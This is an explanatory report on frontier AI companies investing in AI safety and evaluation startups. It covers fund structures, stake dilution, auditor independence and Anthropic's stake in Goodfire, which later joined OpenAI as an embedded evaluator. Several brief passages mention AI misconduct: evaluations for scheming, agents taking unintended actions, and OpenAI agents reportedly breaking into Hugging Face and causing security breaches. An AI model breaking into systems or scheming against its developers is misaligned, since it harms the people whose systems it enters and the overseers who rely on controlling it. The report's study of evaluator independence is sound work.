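# Frontier AI companies as investors in safety and evaluation startups

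## What does it mean for an AI company to own part of a company that tests AI?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general AI models. Some of them, and venture funds linked to them, also invest in startups, including some that study how AI models work, protect them from attack or test them for dangerous abilities. In return, the investor receives an equity stake, meaning shares that make it a part owner of the startup. When an operating company invests in startups for strategic reasons as well as for profit, it is called corporate venture capital. This is common outside AI. Drug companies invest in biotechnology firms, for example, and chipmakers invest in firms that will need chips. The AI case is unusual because some of these startups may later judge the models of their own investor or its rivals, and customers, insurers and governments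 may rely on their findings.

### What safety startups do

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews the developer's safety claims. Testing mostly means giving a model tasks and measuring how far it gets. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has historically measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

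*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An "assessment" may involve either or both. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

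Interpretability startups such as Goodfire, in which Anthropic bought a stake, study how models work internally. Their researchers look for patterns in the numbers that a neural network computes between question and answer, try to work out what each pattern represents, and sometimes alter one to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer can grant for the leading closed models. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts to a model and read the answers. Developers decide who gets more access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats this dependence as a basic constraint on outside scrutiny. So a safety startup may need a developer's goodwill even before the developer invests in it.

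A safety startup can play four roles, and an AI company's stake matters differently in each.

A **toolmaker** sells software, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI coding agent does something suspicious. Customers can try the product and compare it with others. A developer that invests in a toolmaker may simply want the tool to exist.

A **contractor** helps the developer. It might attack a model before release to find weaknesses, then give the results to the developer, which decides what to fix. Nobody expects a contractor to be neutral between the developer and the public, just as nobody expects that of a company's lawyers.

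An **independent evaluator** writes for people outside the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three things that third-party assessments can do: build confidence in safety claims, add independence of method, and supplement the developer's expertise. A contractor could supply the expertise equally well, but confidence and independence are the reasons to use an outside evaluator, and a financial tie could damage both. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes such work as providing additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards, but an evaluation adds little evidence if the developer could have dictated its conclusions.

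A **certifier** decides whether an AI system meets a standard, and others act on the result. An insurer might use it to set a premium, or a government department might buy only certified systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should stop being valid when those change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses organizations with a similar role, recommends that lawmakers require companies to pay for their own assessments but not let them choose the assessor. It also proposes letting assessors report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not get a pass by withholding information.

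An organisation can fit more than one of these categories or move between them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It still evaluates models for frontier AI companies and does joint research with them, but it has also set up a product team to build monitoring tools, with priority for customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Some of its tool customers could therefore be developers whose models it tests. It sold shares to fund the product work, though it named no frontier AI company among the buyers. Participants at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought it obvious that the same organisation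 should not serve developers and later audit them. With few specialists in the field, that separation is hard to arrange, and an investor who buys part of a toolmaker today may own part of an evaluator in three years' time.

Outside evaluators may also start working inside the AI companies they test. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing needs these "embedded evaluators", with access like an employee's. It said tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would see unreleased models, so if a competitor of the company hosting them owned part of the evaluation company, the host would have commercial as well as scientific reasons to worry.

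### How a startup sells shares

Young companies usually spend more than they earn, and many cover the difference by selling stakes to investors in funding rounds. In each round, investors buy on the same or similar terms within a set period, according to the staff glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024). A seed round typically comes first and pays for product development and market research. Series A often follows once the company has some customers and a working idea, and Series B often pays for expansion.

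Seed-stage companies can be hard to value, so investors often postpone setting a valuation. They may lend money through a convertible note, which turns into shares at the next funding round. Or they may sign a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which promises them shares if a later event occurs, such as a new round or a sale of the company. According to the SEC's guide to startup securities, the holder of a SAFE has no ownership interest until that event. An AI company could therefore have a financial interest in the growth of a very young evaluator it funds without owning any of it.

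In the lettered rounds, investors usually buy preferred stock, while founders more commonly hold common stock. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders normally get their money back before common shareholders get anything. They may also have some protection when the company issues more shares, and limited voting rights, such as electing a particular director or approving a major transaction. The percentage owned is therefore a poor guide to influence, since a holder of 3% with a vote on any sale of the company may have more say than a holder of 10% without one.

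The percentage itself depends on the valuation, which comes in two versions. Pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives, and post-money valuation includes that money. The SEC glossary gives the example of an investor who offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If the $1 million is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million after the deal and the investor owns 20% of it. If the $1 million is post-money, the same cheque buys 25%. In general:

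stake = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

When an evaluator issues new shares in a later funding round, each existing owner's percentage shrinks, which is called dilution. Suppose an AI company invests $2 million in an evaluator's Series A at a post-money valuation of $50 million, giving it a 4% stake. The evaluator then raises $40 million in a Series B at a post-money valuation of $200 million. The new investors own 20%, and existing owners keep four fifths of their previous percentages, so the AI company's stake falls to 3.2%. Its shares are still worth $6.4 million, more than three times what it paid. To stay at 4%, it would have to buy another $1.6 million of shares in the Series B. It would be entitled to do so if it held a pro rata right, which lets an investor buy enough of a new round to keep its percentage.

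### Whose money it is

Many startup investors are funds, and a fund separates the people who choose the investments from the people who pay for them. In the common legal form, a limited partnership, the general partner raises the money, picks the startups and manages the fund. The limited partners supply most of the capital, have a limited role in investment decisions, and can lose no more than they put in or promised. According to the SEC's *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), venture funds typically take minority stakes and collect promises of capital, calling in the money as they need it. The manager usually earns a yearly fee plus a share of any profit, usually shortened to "2 and 20" for 2% and 20%.

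News that an AI company has "backed" a safety startup can refer to any of three arrangements, and they are easy to confuse.

One arrangement is a fund that carries an AI company's name, or is publicly tied to it, but invests other people's money. Examples are the OpenAI Startup Fund and the Anthology Fund, which the venture firm Menlo Ventures runs in partnership with Anthropic. The fund owns the shares, and most of the profit goes to whoever supplied the capital. The AI company may still gain a say in which startups get money, or an early relationship with them, even if it earns nothing from the shares.

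When an AI company takes a direct stake, as Anthropic did in Goodfire, it buys the shares with its own money and holds them on its own balance sheet. It keeps any gain and bears any loss. It also signs the investment contract, so it holds any rights the contract grants.

The last arrangement is a private holding, in which an executive or researcher at an AI company buys shares in a startup with their own money. The employer gets no shares or rights and may not know about the purchase. There can still be a conflict of interest, particularly if the same person helps decide which evaluators the employer hires.

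### Which way the ownership runs

So far the developer, or someone close to it, has owned part of the evaluator. An evaluator, one of its employees or one of its funders can also own shares in the developer. The two arrangements create different incentives, though people tend to call both a "conflict of interest". Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a harsh safety report would reduce its value by 1%.

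- The developer owns $5 million of the evaluator's shares: the report costs the developer $1 billion and takes nothing directly from the evaluator.
- The evaluator owns $5 million of the developer's shares: the report costs the evaluator $50,000.

An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the developer ever contacts it. If the developer owns shares in the evaluator instead, the report does not affect the evaluator's own assets, so any pressure has to come through people. The developer has a strong motive to object to a harsh report and, as a shareholder, some standing to do so. The evaluator's managers may also hope the developer will invest more in the next round. A reputation for lenient reports could lower the value of the developer's $5 million stake, but that sum is tiny compared with $1 billion. In both cases, the evaluator may also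 have a reason to be harsh on competitors' models, since a harsh report on one could help the developer.

Evaluators already have policies on financial ties to AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires staff with a financial interest in an organisation to recuse themselves from evaluating it. Under the same norms, Apollo refuses investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It charges them for evaluations, generally at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the outcome. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier AI companies' employees, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to sell, so no developer could own part of it.

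### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long debated such ties, and they distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), from the Texas Society of Certified Public Accountants (TXCPA), defines independence in fact as the auditor's "mental objectivity and impartiality when performing an engagement". Independence in appearance means avoiding situations that a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant facts would see as impairing that objectivity. In the US, the SEC (2022) has stressed that its auditor independence rule requires both. *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, calls both fundamental to investor confidence.

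Whether an evaluator is independent and whether it appears independent are separate questions. One evaluator might take a developer's investment and still write the same report it would have written without it. That evaluator is independent in fact, but a reader who knows about the investment cannot verify this. Another might appear independent because it has no financial ties to the developer, yet soften its criticism because its researchers admire the developer's staff and trust them too readily.

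Appearing independent matters little for a toolmaker, because buyers can test the tool, but an evaluator's report is of little use to outsiders who do not believe it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports workshop participants' view that, when risk models are used to set safety thresholds, the legitimacy of the result depends partly on whether people see the process as independent enough and open to challenge. The accountants' test also assumes an outsider who knows the facts, and private startups seldom publish their shareholder lists, let alone the rights attached to each holding.

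Can outsiders have good reason to trust an evaluator's verdicts on a frontier AI company or its rivals when that company owns part of the evaluator, and if so, on what terms?

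## How do the OpenAI Startup Fund and the Anthology Fund work, and what safety companies have they backed?

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 with $175 million in commitments. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the money from OpenAI's partners, such as Microsoft. Most corporate venture funds invest their parent company's money, but OpenAI was not an investor in this one, according to the fund's website. Any profit would therefore go mainly to Microsoft and the other outside partners.

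OpenAI benefits less directly. The fund backs young companies in fields such as healthcare, law, education, energy and the sciences, and many of them will need to build on an AI developer's model. Its best-known investments include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the coding tool Cursor. *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in Everything Startups' investor directory, notes that the startups do not have to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI still gets to know them early. Safety is not among the fund's listed themes, so its few safety-related investments look like individual choices rather than part of a programme.

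### Why Sam Altman owned the fund

A venture fund's general partner is normally a small company, and whoever owns that company controls the fund. Altman personally owned the general partner of the OpenAI Startup Fund. General partners usually receive 20% of a fund's profit. If a fund's investments grew from $175 million to $325 million, that share would be $30 million.

OpenAI told the news site Axios that the fund's structure was "a temporary arrangement" and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, OpenAI said Altman held legal control only so that the fund could start as quickly as possible.

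Altman had no share of the fund's profits, but he controlled it, and the temporary arrangement lasted more than two years. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and he remained the fund's legal owner in between. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund.

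A March 2024 SEC filing moved control of the OpenAI Startup Fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. Hathaway had run its accelerator programme and led several investments, including the one in Harvey. The handover may have been less abrupt than the headlines suggested, since Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of company filings, lists him as the signatory for a related investment vehicle on 2 February that year.

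The change ended the OpenAI chief executive's control of the fund, but it did not make OpenAI the owner. The fund and OpenAI are still not completely separate, since Everything Startups lists an OpenAI email address for Hathaway.

If the OpenAI Startup Fund had bought shares in an evaluator while Altman owned the fund, OpenAI would have held no shares, but its chief executive would have controlled the shareholder. Apollo Research refuses investments from organisations that it evaluates, but a rule like that, read literally, might not cover such a purchase. To close the gap, an evaluator would have to check who controls a fund as well as whose money is in it.

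### Side vehicles and a second OpenAI fund

By early 2024 the fund reported gross assets of more than $325 million, nearly double its original commitments. That total was not necessarily cash, because funds estimate what their startup shares are worth, often from the price in the latest funding round. Gross assets are also counted before debts are subtracted, and in investment managers' SEC filings they usually include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

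The fund's managers then raised more through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate entities that usually pool money for a single deal. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) lists $10 million in February 2024, $15 million in April and then $5 million from two investors. *weekly pulse issue 03*, from the newsletter charted growth, reports that five SPVs raised over $114 million in total that year.

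Exa's automated summary, *How Much Did OpenAI Startup Fund Raise?* (2026), lists the amounts raised by five vehicles as $10 million, about $25 million, $5 million, $29.9 million and $44.3 million. These add up to $114.2 million, so the published total is correct only if the second vehicle raised $25 million rather than $15 million. VCPost's lower figure may be an early count. Ithildin also lists a sixth vehicle, from July 2025.

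SPVs make it harder to find out who owns part of a startup. Ithildin counts 15 Delaware entities in the OpenAI Startup Fund's family, because each vehicle has its own general partner. The Form D that a vehicle files with the SEC when it raises money states the amount but does not have to identify the startup that will receive it. An evaluator could therefore have an OpenAI-branded shareholder without any public filing connecting the two.

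According to Everything Startups, reports emerged in August 2026 of a second OpenAI fund of $400 million, with OpenAI as the only investor. OpenAI was reportedly looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead it. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) also covered the fund in September. Neither outlet is a strong source, and OpenAI's terms for the fund are not public. If the reports are right, the second fund is much closer to a direct stake than the first, because OpenAI would bear the losses and keep the gains, apart from whatever it paid the manager.

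### How the Anthology Fund works

When Menlo Ventures and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund in July 2024, Anthropic described it as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo". Menlo's side therefore owns the shares in each startup, and neither company describes Anthropic as receiving any of the shares or profit.

Anthropic contributes its technology and its staff's time. At launch, each startup received access to Anthropic's models and $25,000 in credits for using them. By August 2025, the package had grown to $30,000 in Anthropic credits and $100,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud service, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). Founders also get regular contact with Anthropic's staff, quarterly sessions with its leaders and twice-yearly demo days. In the second quarter of 2025, Menlo held a half-day event for them at Anthropic's headquarters,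 where Anthropic's team gave technical talks.

The credits are a small part of what a startup gets. Menlo's investments start at $100,000 and are often far larger. By June 2026 the fund had put about $250 million into more than 60 companies, according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026). That total averages roughly $4 million per company and is two and a half times the fund's announced size. Menlo had said from the start that it hoped to invest again in the most promising companies, which may explain much of the difference.

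For a safety startup, the contact with Anthropic could be worth more than the credits, which pay for ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. An interpretability startup needs access to a model's internals, which neither company lists among the benefits. A founder who regularly meets Anthropic's technical leaders is better placed to ask for that access. That founder may also find it awkward to publish a damaging report about Claude, even though nobody at Anthropic owns a share in the startup.

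Menlo Ventures chooses the Anthology Fund's companies. Its launch page for the fund, *Powering AI Innovation*, names an investment team of Menlo partners. Founders can apply at any time and expect an answer within two weeks. Those who advance meet the team, then Menlo examines the business in detail and makes a final decision. Anthropic's leaders "work closely" with the Menlo partners to support the startups, but the published process gives them no vote or veto.

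Anthropic's interests still affect which companies get money. Menlo's 2025 update listed three types of investment it makes through the fund, including supporting investments in "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic". Startups do not have to build on Claude, but Menlo looks for "some key alignment with Anthropic" and with its own view of where AI is going. An evaluator might meet that test by making tools that Anthropic wants, or by supporting Anthropic's argument that developers should test their models more carefully. An evaluator known mainly for harsh reports on Claude would have a harder case to make, even if Anthropic never commented on its application.

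One of the fund's five original themes was "trust and safety tooling". Menlo defined this on its launch page as tools "at or above the model layer", meaning tools that work on a model itself or on the applications people build with it, and said it wanted "scalable, profitable solutions". The theme suits companies that make tools, such as filters that block dangerous requests or software that monitors what an AI agent does with a company's files. It suits independent evaluators less well, because free public reports on dangerous capabilities bring in little revenue, although a company that sold testing to developers might also qualify.

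| | OpenAI Startup Fund (2021) | Second OpenAI fund (reported 2026) | Anthology Fund (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose money?** | Microsoft and other outside partners | OpenAI's | Menlo Ventures' |
| **Who decides?** | Altman had legal control until March 2024, then Hathaway | OpenAI was reportedly seeking a venture capitalist to lead it | Menlo's partners, partly with Anthropic's strategic interests in mind |
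| **Who owns the shares?** | The fund and its SPVs, for their outside investors | The fund, for OpenAI | Menlo's side |
| **What does the AI company gain?** | Early relationships with startups, but no investment profit | Early relationships and the investment profit | Early relationships, users for Claude and help for companies it finds useful |

If each of these funds bought $5 million of shares in the same evaluator and the shares tripled in value, each fund would make a $10 million profit on them. Before any payment to the managers, OpenAI would receive all the profit from its second fund and none from its first, and Anthropic would receive none from the Anthology Fund.

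Ten million dollars would matter little to either AI company, however. They can have strategic reasons to help an evaluator whether or not they share in the profit, and the evaluator may want their goodwill either way. Money from the first OpenAI fund or the Anthology Fund could therefore still do harm, even though the AI company owns no shares. Share ownership matters more for legal rights. With Anthology money, any voting or information rights go to Menlo's side, which also has a stake in Anthropic worth about $14 billion.

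### Did Anthropic invest in Basecamp Research?

Basecamp Research, a London company, collects DNA from remote places, trains AI models on it and uses the models to design treatments. In September 2026 it raised $140 million in a round led by the venture firm S32.

*Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA* (Ingham, 2026) lists Anthropic among the investors. *NVIDIA, Anthropic, Pharma Chiefs Invest in Basecamp Research* (Robinson, 2026) describes Anthropic as taking part "through its Anthology Fund". But *Basecamp Research Raised $140 Million Series C* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026), which drew on Basecamp's own press release, names the participant as "Menlo Ventures' Anthology Fund".

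HedgeCo.Net's account best matches Anthropic's description of the fund, which implies that Menlo's side owns the Basecamp shares. The reports do not establish that Anthropic has a direct stake in Basecamp, though the headlines name Anthropic.

The Anthology Fund's holding in Basecamp is probably small. Basecamp told reporters that its valuation was "very close" to $1 billion, while HedgeCo.Net cited other coverage that put it at about $800 million after the round. If both figures are post-money valuations, the new investors together bought between 14% and 17.5% of the company. The Anthology Fund was one of more than ten participants, alongside the chipmaker NVIDIA and the British government's AI investment fund.

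Anthropic has other ties to Basecamp. It is a partner in the Trillion Gene Atlas, the biological data collection Basecamp uses to train its models, and the two companies have collaborated on Anthropic's Claude Science. Anthropic can therefore benefit from Basecamp's success without owning a stake in the company.

Basecamp also shows that safety is a small part of what the Anthology Fund does. Healthcare and scientific research were among its interests from the start, and in 2025 it backed Chai Discovery, which builds AI models for finding new drugs. That year it also invested in Turing, which provides AI labs with staff, data and tools, and OpenRouter, which gives customers a single way to use many developers' models. Neither is a safety startup, but both deal with several AI developers, so Anthropic's rivals might want to know who owns part of them.

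### Which safety startups have they backed?

The known investments include cybersecurity, biosecurity and interpretability startups. The list is probably incomplete, since Menlo mentioned unannounced investments in its 2025 update.

The OpenAI Startup Fund backed Adaptive Security, which trains companies' employees to recognise AI-assisted fraud. Adaptive Security sends them fake messages and calls, including imitations of their own executives, and measures who falls for them. Signal's *Investing Profile* of Hathaway lists a $55 million Series A in April 2025 and an $81 million Series B that December. Those totals include other investors, among them Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Ventures, so the OpenAI fund contributed less. Because Adaptive Security tests employees rather than AI models, its customers can check whether their staff become harder to fool, and they don't rely on it to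 judge whether an OpenAI model is safe.

The Anthology Fund backed Astrix Security, which protects the passwords and access keys that software and AI agents use to log in to other systems. Cisco, the networking company, had bought Astrix by June 2026, ending the fund's interest in it. If a developer's competitor bought an evaluator in the same way, readers would need to reassess the evaluator's reports on that developer, whatever its earlier investors had promised.

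Valthos, a biosecurity company, builds software to detect biological threats and speed up the design of medical defences against them. When it launched in October 2025, it announced $30 million from investors including the OpenAI Startup Fund. It mainly aims to limit the damage if someone creates a dangerous pathogen, with or without AI. It could face a conflict of interest if a government asked it which AI models posed the greatest biological risk, but answering that question is not its core business.

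Red Queen Bio, another biosecurity startup, has come closer to evaluating its investor's models. It develops defences against biological threats that AI might help create, and in November 2025 it announced a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI itself. The following month, OpenAI published the results of a joint laboratory experiment in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard procedure for copying pieces of DNA and Red Queen Bio's scientists tried them. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

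An OpenAI-funded startup helped produce evidence about how useful an OpenAI model could be in a biology laboratory. Other scientists can repeat a laboratory experiment, which limits how far an investor's interests could distort the result. OpenAI's interests were also mixed, because a large improvement is good publicity for a model it sells to researchers but also suggests that the model might help someone with harmful aims. The usual worry is that an evaluator will play down the abilities of its investor's model, and a 79-fold improvement gives little sign of that. Outsiders would find it harder to detect influence over which experiments the two companies ran and which results they published.

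Goodfire has received funding from both the Anthology Fund and Anthropic itself. Menlo describes Goodfire's products as interpretability tools. They could be used to help a developer improve a model or to look for problems the developer had missed.

| Startup | Investor | Date and size of round | Main work | Does it test the investor's models? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Security | OpenAI Startup Fund | April 2025, $55 million; December 2025, $81 million | Training staff to resist AI-assisted fraud | No, it guards against misuse | Signal |
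| Valthos | OpenAI Startup Fund | October 2025, $30 million | Detecting and countering biological threats | No, it guards against misuse | Company announcement |
| Red Queen Bio | OpenAI directly | November 2025, $15 million | Defences against biological threats | Partly, through a joint experiment with GPT-5 | Company and OpenAI announcements |
| Astrix Security | Anthology Fund | Cisco had bought it by June 2026 | Protecting software and AI agents' access to other systems | No, it protects customers' systems | The Next Web |
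| Goodfire | Anthology Fund, and Anthropic directly | Second quarter of 2025 (Anthology Fund) | Interpretability tools | It could, with access to a model's internals | Menlo Ventures |

None of these five companies mainly publishes independent assessments of frontier models. Three mostly protect people or organisations from attacks, so an AI company's investment raises few questions about their independence. Red Queen Bio and Goodfire need more care because their work can produce evidence about the models themselves, though the conflict of interest depends on the task. OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio would be a concern if the company reported publicly on whether OpenAI's newest model could help build a biological weapon, but not if it designed a treatment.

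### What a stock market listing reveals

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Public companies must publish detailed accounts, but US accounting rules generally let them combine small minority holdings into a single total, so the accounts may not name every startup they have invested in. The Next Web put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion in June, so a $5 million stake in an evaluator is far too small to need its own line. For stakes of that size, outsiders will still depend mostly on what the AI company or the startup chooses to announce.

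Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, Class N, held mainly by its strategic business partners. These shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, though they generally become ordinary voting shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A safety evaluation startup could sell similar shares to an AI developer. The developer would then ordinarily have no vote on the startup's board members, but it could still refuse to invest again after a harsh report.

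## What happened after Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire?

In April 2025 Anthropic invested in the interpretability startup Goodfire. Nineteen months later, Goodfire agreed to send researchers to OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, to examine OpenAI's models. By then OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

### How Goodfire reads and edits a model

Researchers call the numbers that a neural network computes between question and answer its activations. One number on its own rarely means anything clear, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Goodfire's early product relied on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, or "features", from a large collection. Leaving out a constant term, the autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

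x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping most f values at zero.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that give it a high f. If these are all passages of flattery, the feature probably relates to flattery. Researchers can then add or subtract the feature's d while the model is running and see whether the model flatters people more or less. If its behavior changes as expected, that supports the label, though the feature may also have other effects that nobody has noticed.

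Goodfire offered this method to outside developers through Ember, an online service that worked with models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named Apollo Research among the early users. Goodfire could study Llama without Meta's help because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Goodfire would have needed Anthropic's help to study a closed model such as Claude in the same way.

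### Anthropic joins the Series A

Goodfire's seed investors included Lightspeed Venture Partners and the Anthology Fund. Goodfire then became the first company in the fund to raise a Series A, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Menlo led the $50 million round in April 2025, less than a year after Goodfire was founded. Anthropic invested its own money in the round, and Menlo described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

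Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the decision in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. He called the study of models' internal mechanisms "among the best bets" for turning opaque neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer. That is a reason to fund a company that makes tools, and nothing in his statement suggests that Anthropic expected Goodfire to evaluate anyone's models, although Goodfire did say it would work closely with frontier developers.

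Anthropic also knew the field well. Its co-founder Chris Olah had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Nick Cammarata, who had since joined Goodfire. Another Goodfire researcher, Lee Sharkey, had co-founded Apollo Research, and Goodfire's co-founder Tom McGrath had helped found Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The field had so few specialists that an interpretability startup could hardly avoid personal ties to the companies whose models it might later examine.

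The Series A also gave Menlo a seat on Goodfire's board, which went to Menlo partner Deedy Das. Neither Menlo nor Goodfire announced a seat for Anthropic. As a director, Das is supposed to act in Goodfire's interests, but his employer is also a major investor in Anthropic. Menlo's seat therefore ties Goodfire to Anthropic more closely than Anthropic's small shareholding might suggest.

### From examining models to training them

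Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists eight other investors, including Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Anthropic is not on the list, which ends with "and others". It could be one of those others, but startups like to advertise well-known backers, so Anthropic probably did not buy more shares.

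By then Goodfire was selling what it called a "model design environment", a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. It was also putting more effort into training. In one project, it used what it could detect inside a language model to guide reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This halved the model's hallucinations, false statements it presents as fact.

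Goodfire later released Silico, a tool that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that preserved the broader improvements gained in training.

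These products make Goodfire more useful to a frontier AI company, but they also require the company to share more with Goodfire. A customer who wants to know why a finished model flatters people might only need to share the model. To learn which training examples caused the flattery, the customer would also have to share its training data and several saved versions of the model. Developers guard that material closely because it could help a competitor build a better model.

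Much of Goodfire's business has little to do with this kind of work. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic (a hospital group) and the Arc Institute (a biology research centre). It has studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of possible markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. An investor could want a stake in Goodfire for its biomedical work alone.

### How much is Anthropic's stake worth?

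Anthropic reportedly invested $1 million, or 2% of the Series A, at a post-money valuation of $200 million. Goodfire's announcement includes neither figure, so the sums below are only as reliable as those reports.

At that valuation, $1 million bought 0.5% of Goodfire. If the $1.25 billion valuation in the Series B included the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company and reduced Anthropic's stake to 0.44%. If the valuation excluded the new money, the stake fell to 0.45%.

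| | Value of Goodfire | Anthropic's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Series A, April 2025** | $200 million (reported) | 0.5% | $1 million |
| **Series B, February 2026** | $1.25 billion | 0.44% | $5.5 million |
| **OpenAI's reported interest, 2026** | $5 billion | 0.44% | $22 million |

Anthropic would have made 22 times its money at the price OpenAI reportedly considered. But Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion in June 2026 was about 40,000 times the value of the stake, which is like a person with $200,000 having $5 invested. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would risk a scandal over Goodfire's reports to protect an investment that small.

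The true figure could be somewhat different. Goodfire may have issued more shares to its employees, which would reduce Anthropic's percentage. Anthropic may have sold its shares or bought more. Keeping its stake at 0.5% in the Series B would have cost only about $750,000. The Anthology Fund's shares from the seed round are separate.

The calculation also leaves out what Anthropic might gain from Goodfire's research. A method that made Claude easier to understand or correct could be worth far more than $22 million to Anthropic. But Anthropic could get much of that benefit without owning shares, as a customer or by reading what Goodfire publishes.

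### OpenAI considers buying Goodfire

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026. While staff investigated the breaches, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price under consideration was at least four times Goodfire's Series B valuation from that February.

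The two companies discussed both a partnership and a purchase. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. A purchase would have given OpenAI back some expertise it once had.

Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable in another way, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that relays The Information's reporting. This second-hand explanation is ambiguous. Goodfire's leaders may have thought they could do more for AI safety by working with several developers, expected the company to be worth more than $5 billion later, or both. The two motives fit together, since a Goodfire owned by OpenAI would have struggled to persuade Anthropic or Google to give it access to their models' internals.

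A sale would have brought Anthropic about $22 million but given a competitor a leading interpretability team. Anthropic would almost certainly have preferred Goodfire to stay independent. Neither the Series A announcement nor Menlo's account of the deal mentions any right for Anthropic to block a sale, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it tried to.

Menlo had more money at stake. Suppose it had bought half of the Series A shares, or 12.5% of Goodfire, and no more after that. The Series B would have reduced this to 11%, worth $550 million at a price of $5 billion. But Menlo would lose about the same amount if its $14 billion stake in Anthropic fell by 4%. A Menlo director voting on a sale to OpenAI would therefore have had reason to consider the effect on Anthropic, even if nobody at Anthropic had contacted them.

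### What Goodfire does inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had chosen Goodfire as one of four "embedded assessors", its name for embedded evaluators. The other three were METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. In September Altman had promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

Goodfire's role is to provide interpretability researchers and use its own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. In the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

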